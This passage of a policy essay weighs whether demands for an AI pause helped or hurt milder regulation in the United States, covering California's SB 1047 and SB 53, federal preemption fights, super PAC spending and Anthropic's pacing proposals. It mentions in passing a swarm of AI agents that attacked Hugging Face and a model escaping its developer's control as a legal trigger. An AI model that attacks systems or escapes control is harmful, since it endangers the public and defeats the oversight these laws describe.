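If the proposed ban has had an effect, it was most likely a change to the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. In September, Casar had emphasised that his stronger bill would ban recursive self-improvement, which he called "AI building AI".

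We would expect this if a strong demand had drawn attention to a danger and a moderate legislator had then offered a milder response. But Scripps News was already carrying new reports about AI building its own successors when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Senator Maria Cantwell, in a separate policy framework, also asks companies to report unsafe recursive self-improvement. Trahan may have been reacting to the reports, to the election result, or to colleagues who had no interest in a ban.

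Trahan may lose Obernolte's support over her changes. He hadn't signed on to them, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. If the ban encouraged her to ask for more, it could have made her bill stronger but less likely to become law, since a president would presumably be less willing to sign a safety bill that had lost its main Republican sponsor. Her change on state laws could equally explain Obernolte's reluctance, because he originally wanted the bill partly to create a single national rule.

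### Data centres and electricity bills

People have also demanded a halt to new data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI. Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and many communities have tried to impose local restrictions. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a Tom's Hardware count that about 45 data-centre measures were on ballots in November 2026 and voters passed about 33 restrictive ones. Crowell & Moring says that voters passed more than 40. The two counts may define the measures differently, but on either count most of the restrictions passed.

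Weaker rules on electricity costs have gone further in Congress than the AI safety bills. Representative Greg Landsman introduced a bill in April 2026 to make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. On 16 September, the House voted 417 to 3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

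On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader bill that would direct federal regulators to protect households from data centres' power costs, though the bill still faced amendments and a final vote. Companies have also made voluntary promises on energy and infrastructure costs through a White House pledge.

The bargaining argument fits this case better than it fits the superintelligence ban. A town can often refuse a building permit without waiting for Congress, and a company that loses a site loses time and money. The threat is credible, so a developer has good reason to offer to pay for power lines if that would win residents over. European opponents of genetically modified crops had a similar advantage, because companies there already needed permission.

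However, a simpler explanation is that worry about electricity bills could have produced both the ballot measures and the federal bills, without one affecting the other. People with that worry may want a halt to construction or a rule that makes data centres pay, and many would accept both. The House vote isn't strong evidence of bargaining either, since almost anyone could support a bill that only asks state regulators to consider a rule.

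The Senate vote shows that a popular weaker measure can still fail. Representative Nanette Barragán, a Democrat, had welcomed the House bill as "a first step" and said that Congress must do more. If Senate Democrats blocked the bill because they wanted stronger rules, then the demand for stronger regulation helped defeat a weaker law. But they may have had unrelated reasons, such as objecting to the procedure or wanting to deny Republicans a victory before the elections.

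Landes attributes the ballot measures mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so it would also be a mistake to count them as votes for a pause on AI. A voter who rejects a nearby data centre may not object to the company building it in another state, where it could train the same model.

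## What followed the demands for licensing and limits on large models?

Licensing had a better start in Washington than a pause did because the head of a leading AI company, OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked for it. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, about eight weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules, Altman said he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release.

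Later in the hearing, he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He had in mind artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), which he said might take a long time. OpenAI was therefore asking for a licence that its existing products wouldn't need. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred rules for particular high-risk uses and didn't ask for a licence. She worried that a debate about a new agency would slow regulation of present dangers.

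That September, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law, archived as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). An independent body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", on condition that they test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. GPT-4 was already on the market, so the senators' proposal covered what Altman had exempted. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress has not passed one.

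When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he told senators that government approval of models before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, applies the same word to proposals that developers vet their own systems before release, a much weaker duty than government approval, which is a licence. On either account, Altman had turned against something close to what he proposed in 2023.

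Nothing in these accounts connects his change of mind to the campaign for a pause, and there are simpler explanations. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and the hearing was about beating China. OpenAI also had far more to lose from a delayed release than in 2023, because ChatGPT now had more than 500 million weekly users.

### An order against licensing, followed by something like a licence

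President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It ends with the sentence that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Press summaries often present the order as ruling out mandatory licensing, but this sentence only prevents Section 3 from being read as authorizing it.

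Officials therefore can't rely on that section to require a licence. They can still use any powers other laws give them, and Congress can still pass a licensing law.

Companies seem to have influenced the order. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access rather than 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions reports that the White House edited the order in response to industry concerns.

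Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this limit, and it released the model more widely after the administration agreed to that in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The Center is a progressive think tank and a critic of the president, but its main evidence comes from OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI could perhaps have refused the request, but it had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models.

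The closest thing to licensing in the United States so far has come from an administration that says it opposes licensing. Officials acted after Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. They used a power they already had, so they didn't need a vote in Congress, and there is no sign that they needed a public campaign for a pause either.

### One number, several uses

Altman's phrase "a certain scale of capabilities" left open how officials would know which models to license. Legislators have mostly used training compute instead. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. But the same kind of number can serve very different purposes:

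| Rule or proposal | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10^26 | The developer reports its training and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, if training also costs over $100 million | The developer must have a safety plan, a shutdown capability and yearly audits |
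| Sanders-Casar Act, 2026 | 10^25 | Work stops until a new department has its staff and rules |
| Treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | 10^24 | Nobody may train the model |

In Europe, a company whose model passes 10^25 operations takes on more duties but can continue, whereas the Sanders-Casar Act would make it wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would go further and cap the computation used in training. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the cap would forbid anyone to train a model of that size again.

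People who fear a cap have reason to be suspicious of reporting thresholds, because a government that collects compute figures has some of the information it would need to enforce a cap. So far, American governments haven't used the figures that way. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order's 10^26 threshold remains in state laws and in the FRONTIER Act, where it still triggers duties rather than a halt.

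As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so a fixed threshold covers more of them without any new vote. A rule written for five very large companies may eventually cover a university. Legislators have dealt with this by adding a second test, such as the cost of training or the developer's revenue, which exempts smaller companies.

### What California dropped

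California produced the best comparison between a tougher bill and a milder one. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's SB 53. Neither bill contained a pause, a cap or a licence, so both count as weaker measures, although SB 1047 came closer to being a strong one.

| Provision | SB 1047 (final version, vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
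|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a redacted version published | Required and published |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent |
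| Shutdown capability | Required before training | No equivalent |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | No equivalent |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Required | No equivalent |
| Penalties | For the gravest violations, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeats | Up to $1 million per violation |
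| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's publishing and reporting requirements but dropped the duties that would have restricted how a company trains or releases a model. It also reduced the penalties. If the computing for a training run cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first grave violation could have reached $100 million under SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

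Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, limits most of its duties to developers above a certain revenue, and takes no more account of the setting. Unless Newsom changed his mind about both points, he probably cared more about how burdensome the duties were than about the objections he emphasised.

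### Why did the second bill succeed?

Wiener seems to have learned from SB 1047 what to leave out. The AI provisions he first put into SB 53, in early 2025, covered only whistleblowers and the public computing cluster, which had been among the least disputed parts of SB 1047. Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they published a report favouring transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener added both to the bill in July. By then Newsom would have found it awkward to reject the bill, since much of it came from his own advisers. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, it also referred to the lessons of SB 1047.

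By the time of SB 53, the largest developers had also begun to publish the kind of safety plans it required, and several had signed a European code of practice with similar commitments, so complying would require few changes. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Congress had not replaced it. Even in his veto message, Newsom had accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress didn't.

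It is harder to find evidence that SB 1047 helped by making SB 53 look mild. The positions of the companies at first seem to fit:

| Company | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for compliance with federal or European rules to count, and welcomed the law after Newsom signed it |
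| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Opposed it | Remained critical |

SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, so we don't need a contrast effect to explain why companies disliked it less. Even a company lawyer who had never heard of SB 1047 would have found SB 53 cheap to comply with. When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry grow, not as a compromise between SB 1047 and no law.

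A bargaining explanation is more plausible. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, so companies knew that only the governor's veto had stopped it, and he was due to leave office in January 2027. They had a reason to accept a mild law before a less friendly governor could sign a tough one. The threat of a tough state law was credible, unlike that of a national pause in 2025, but none of the companies said it was why they softened their position.

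New York provides something closer to a test of whether SB 1047 made similar bills look ordinary by contrast. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate. Like SB 1047, it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul did not accept the bill as it was, though she might have if SB 1047 had made such bills look ordinary.

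Instead, she signed the RAISE Act in December, only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's revenue test of $500 million. New York's law remained a little tougher in places, with incident reports due within 72 hours and a new office to oversee developers. By then, the obvious comparison was California's milder SB 53, which made the RAISE Act look strict. SB 53 seems to have done more to weaken the RAISE Act than an earlier tough bill, which failed, had done to strengthen it.

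Learning and changed circumstances can account for most of what happened in California. Even if SB 53 also benefited from looking mild beside a stricter bill, that bill required audits and shutdown switches, not a ban, so the case is weak evidence about whether demanding a ban would also help a milder measure.

### Did SB 1047 provoke the attempt to block state laws?

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the year's main budget bill. *Why Congress Should Stop State AI Laws*, a newsletter post supporting the moratorium, claims that SB 1047 "motivated the State AI Law Moratorium in the first place". If so, the campaign for a modest state law led to a proposal that nearly took away every state's power to regulate AI.

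The post includes no testimony from the people who wrote the moratorium, and its author wanted readers to see state bills as the work of one dangerous movement. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter of limiting state rules, gave a broader account in his opening statement at the May 2025 hearing. As transcribed by Lima-Strong, he blamed Biden's executive order for inspiring "similar efforts in state legislatures across the country" and didn't mention SB 1047. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry economist's count reported by Broadband Breakfast. Most of these bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and a company that wanted a single national rule would have had many to object to even without SB 1047.

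SB 1047 had also been dead for eight months, though supporters of the moratorium could still have feared imitations, and the newsletter post mentions a similar attempt in New York. The bill was probably one cause among several, but this would be an example of backlash against a weaker measure, not against a demand to stop AI development.

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and that failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The attempts since the first one have gradually offered more in return:

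| Attempt | What states would lose | New federal duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Power to enforce AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Some federal broadband money, if their AI laws were "onerous" | None |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Only laws that conflict with the federal one | Audits for political bias, and child safety rules |
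| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on how companies build models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Safety plans, incident reports and regular outside evaluations |

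Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026) describes Blackburn's draft, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the terms of the June draft. The June draft restored the outside audits that SB 53 had omitted, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in California's law.

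This looks like bargaining. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to remove state laws without offering any federal safety rules, and they lost. A year later, they were offering audits. State laws seem to have become what industry would face without a deal, and because industry wanted to escape them, Congress could offer relief as part of a trade. The offer still wasn't enough for many of the states' defenders. Tech Times reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the June draft within hours.

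### The bill that Anthropic wrote

Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. Politico obtained the text in October 2026, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises it. The bill would require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular reviews by independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay themselves. In return, it would override state and local rules on the same subjects.

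The government would be able to stop a model only if the danger were imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could act alone. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order directly.

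Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports that Anthropic, long seen as the company most supportive of safety rules, had to defend itself. But the draft seems unlikely to be a reaction to demands for a ban. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), traces its ideas to a framework that Anthropic published in June, three months before Sanders and Casar announced their proposal. The requirement for a judge makes more sense as protection against what the Commerce Department did to Mythos and Fable in June, though neither account gives this as Anthropic's reason.

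If that is the reason, a strong measure did make a company more interested in a weaker law, but the government had already used that measure. The measure also made the company want a law that would limit strong measures in future. Both effects fit the bargaining model.

### Did money punish the moderates?

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to influence who writes them. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Supporters of stricter rules responded with a rival group, Public First, to which Anthropic pledged $20 million. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech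 titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

Leading the Future's first major target was Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored a law on safety plans and incident reports, not a pause. An affiliated committee spent over $8 million against him, according to election filings cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). He lost the Democratic primary in June.

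The spending against Bores may not have decided the race. Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, more than the winning side spent, and he might have lost anyway. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future lost support because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't give again.

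The totals for November are even harder to interpret:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of about 85%, against 59% for Public First, but it gave money to many candidates who were certain to win. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis in The Intercept summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

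Sponsoring a state AI law didn't end a politician's career. Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Some politicians Leading the Future supported have also disappointed it. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

The spending could still discourage legislators from introducing bills, an effect that election results don't show and nobody can count. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from AI safety altogether. But two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, which could offset the donations' influence on legislators.

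Money may also have more influence in Congress than in elections, because stopping a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, hinted at this after the election.

The dates suggest that this was not a backlash against demands for a pause, since Leading the Future began two months before the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence and a year before the Sanders-Casar Act. The group presented itself as a response to a patchwork of state laws. Its advertisements often didn't mention AI, so they probably didn't persuade many voters that supporters of audits really wanted bans.

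### If opponents call every bill extreme

Some opponents made that link openly. The newsletter post in favour of the moratorium describes AI safety advocates as a movement trying to slow AI down or "ban it entirely", and treats state bills as a disguised way to do so. As evidence, it claims that MIRI has admitted that most of the large AI safety organisations hide their real aims. This is the clearest case of assimilation in the dispute over state laws, because an organisation that openly wants a halt gave an opponent material to use against groups that ask for less. Hunt used similar but milder language when he warned against "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

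People who favour asking for a pause reply that SB 1047 was about as modest as a law on catastrophic risk could be, and that companies fought it as if it were a ban. If opponents will call any bill extreme, they argue, moderation wins no goodwill and campaigners may as well ask for what they think is necessary.

At a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz warned against regulation of "even the supposedly benign kind" and called guidance documents a wolf in sheep's clothing, although guidance imposes no duties on anyone. A senator who sees guidance as a threat won't support an audit bill just because it leaves out licensing. Cruz would presumably have said the same if nobody had ever proposed a pause on AI development.

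The link between SB 1047 and fears of extinction didn't depend on the pause letter either. One of the bill's sponsoring organisations was an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 had organised a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made no demands, and Altman signed it. Opponents could have used the statement alone to portray the bill as the work of doomsayers.

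The second half of the reply is weaker, because the opposition to SB 1047 wasn't uniform. Anthropic moved from asking for changes to cautious support after Wiener amended the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it as "well-intentioned but ill informed", a criticism that a better-drafted bill could address. When Wiener proposed a new bill with fewer duties, several companies that had fought him dropped their opposition and the governor signed it. The weaker bill didn't satisfy the people who call every rule extreme, but it left fewer people with power who agreed with them.

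SB 53 passed without the release ban, the shutdown requirement or the audits. A campaigner who thinks those were the parts that would have prevented a disaster may consider it a poor result for two years' work.

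## Does calling a strong measure unrealistic make it so?

Scott Wiener could find out what California's governor would accept by sending him a second bill. Nobody can test the political chances of a pause on AI development as easily, so people deciding whether to support one listen to what informed groups say about its chances. If a credible group says that a pause can't happen, some legislators, donors and volunteers will put their effort elsewhere, and the pause may then fail partly because of the prediction.

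Suppose ten senators privately favour a pause. Three will say so publicly whatever happens. The other seven don't want to look foolish, so they will say so only if they expect at least six public supporters. If a respected adviser tells them that three senators will back the pause, the seven will keep quiet and her forecast will be correct. If she tells them that all ten will back it, the seven will join in and that forecast will be correct too.

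A prediction can be self-fulfilling only if listeners care about the odds and trust the speaker, and enough of them are waiting to see what others do. If the seven senators actually oppose a pause, the adviser's forecast of three supporters is correct, and a forecast of ten would embarrass her. An outsider who sees three senators backing a pause can't tell whether the other seven oppose it or held back because of the forecast. Most of the dispute about whether pessimism is self-fulfilling stems from this difficulty.

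### A new position in the middle

A group can also hurt a strong measure just by proposing something milder. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen calls this the reasonable moderate effect, the reverse of the radical flank effect. When a debate has two sides, someone who wants to push one of them out of the Overton window can create a new position between them, which turns that side into the extreme.

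In Lermen's example, a party is exploring a cave for riches when stones start to fall. Some want to go deeper, others want to leave at once, and the moderates suggest putting on helmets and continuing carefully. Then a large rock falls. This might have been the moment to turn back, but the moderates finally persuade the reckless explorers to wear helmets.

This resembles the compromise effect found in shoppers, with the strong measure as the option that loses support. How much this matters depends on how close the strong measure was to winning. Suppose 100 people split 55 to 45 in favour of leaving the cave. If the helmet plan attracts 25 of those who wanted to leave and 15 of the others, only 30 still want to leave, and they no longer have a majority. If only 20 people had wanted to leave, they would have lost without the helmet plan too, and with it everyone at least gets a helmet.

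Lermen offers a story without data, and in the story the cave is collapsing. But part of it applies well to AI. The moderates also say that leaving would be pointless because the cave will still collapse if anyone keeps digging, and coordination is impossible. In such a small party, their own refusal to leave is a large part of the coordination problem.

### The dispute over Responsible Scaling Policies

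AI safety advocates were having this argument by late 2023. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. Leahy and Gabe, who wanted to stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence, complained that Dario Amodei was using the policy to present a moratorium on development as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They added that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted such policies, described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

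Leahy and Gabe discussed a halt with investors, politicians and AI safety researchers. They say people told them many times that they held a minority view, and that most of the AI safety community didn't want to stop. This is an advocate's account of private conversations, but it is the most direct testimony available for the self-fulfilling effect, because listeners were using what the experts appeared to think as a reason to reject a halt.

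Leahy and Gabe also believed that many of these experts privately wanted a halt but kept quiet because they thought it infeasible. They called this lying. A commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at the organisations in question believed in a halt at all. If they didn't, they weren't misleading anyone about the support for one.

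Anthropic's defenders could also point out that the policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. They could argue that this was itself a conditional pause, and that a leading company's acceptance of the principle may have made pausing more respectable.

That defence weakened in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise to stop is a poor replacement for a moratorium if it lapses when rivals catch up, because that is when a company is under the most pressure to continue. Still, the change doesn't show that the original policy prevented a moratorium. Governments had shown little sign of adopting one in 2023, so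 this case looks more like the cave in which only 20 people wanted to leave.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm they were safe, but said this did not mean halting training.

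He also explained why he thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His reasons concern how useful the time would be and include no prediction about politics.

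In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

These are mostly reasons not to want a pause. Only the one about authoritarian states concerns whether a pause could happen, and the worry there is that some countries would stop while others didn't. Amodei would have been clearer if he had made the two claims separately. People can argue about whether a pause is desirable, but anyone who accepts that it is infeasible has little reason to consider that question.

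When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is partly describing his own plans. A pause would require the leading AI companies to stop, either voluntarily or under a law that they would probably lobby against. He runs one of those companies, so his own decisions affect whether a pause is feasible. Karpf (2026) also notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Listeners therefore have some reason to discount what he says about outside obstacles, although he presumably knows what Anthropic will accept.

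Yet the legislation Amodei outlines is stricter than most of what moderates have asked for. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every frontier model, and the government could block a company from training or releasing one that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. This waiting period is itself a strong measure on a small scale, because it delays development. If Lermen is right, Amodei's plan makes a full pause look more extreme, and by the same logic it should make a bill that only requires audits look mild.

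Anthropic said it would adopt a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

Most of the critics replied that this was too little. Common Dreams collected several of their responses. Casar wrote that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and repeated that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, said that the proposed waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Olle Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the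 Grand Canyon. Häggström had earlier accused Amodei of proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50 when he needed to stop the car. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the difference in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his model, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would postpone these by about two weeks and four weeks. Its six-week training delay would gain only two or three days. These medians are very uncertain, but they suggest that the middle position would deliver only a small part of what supporters of a pause want.

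Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was the October draft that would override state rules. Amodei takes nearly the opposite position in the November essay. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Bullock suggested that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

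That test would also help here. If Anthropic backed the bill, it would be easier to believe that Amodei is asking for the most he thinks he can get, while if it opposed the bill, his judgement that a pause is infeasible would look more like a preference.

### Private support and public silence

The seven quiet senators are doing what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes people who misstate what they want because of social pressure. When many people do this, it can lead to pluralistic ignorance, where most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't. Opinion then appears stable until a few people speak up. Those who were nearly ready to speak join them, which encourages the next group, and support that already existed seems to appear suddenly.

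Something like this may have happened among AI executives in September. Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier the day it appeared, and wrote that the subject had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. If one executive's statement could bring out that much agreement, an equally prominent statement that a pause is impossible might keep some agreement hidden. But these companies had all just watched the Hugging Face incident, and their executives risked little by endorsing a slowdown with no date or speed attached.

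There is good evidence of pluralistic ignorance about climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Unsure people tend to guess near 50%, which would account for some of the underestimate. But this alone wouldn't bring the averages below 50%, so people also wrongly thought supporters were a minority.

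Politicians make similar mistakes. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) analyzed 3,765 survey responses from American state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. Broockman and Skovron suggest this may be because conservative citizens contacted politicians more often. A legislator who hears about AI mainly from company lobbyists could similarly underestimate support for a pause, though one who gets hundreds of emails from PauseAI might overestimate it.

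These mistakes matter for policy only if correcting them changes what people support. In experiments reported in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, Mildenberger and Tingley (2019) found that support for climate policies rose after people revised their beliefs about what others thought. This doesn't establish the claim about AI, since a voter could learn that a pause is popular and still think that Congress will never pass one. A direct experiment would have the same expert tell some people that a pause can't pass and others that it can, then compare the two groups' support for it.

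### How popular is a pause?

If few people support a pause, those who call it unrealistic haven't hidden broad support for it. Poll results on a pause depend heavily on the question. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of voters supported the bill in a September poll. About a week later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

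Both results can be right. Someone may like a bill that bans superintelligence and leaves ChatGPT alone, and still not want AI development to stop. The answer options also matter, because people asked about a single bill choose between support and opposition, while people asked a question that mentions slowing down can choose a compromise. Some who would choose a pause over carrying on as before will presumably take the compromise, as Lermen would expect, while others who take it probably just prefer it.

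Other surveys have asked about the pace of AI or about regulation in general:

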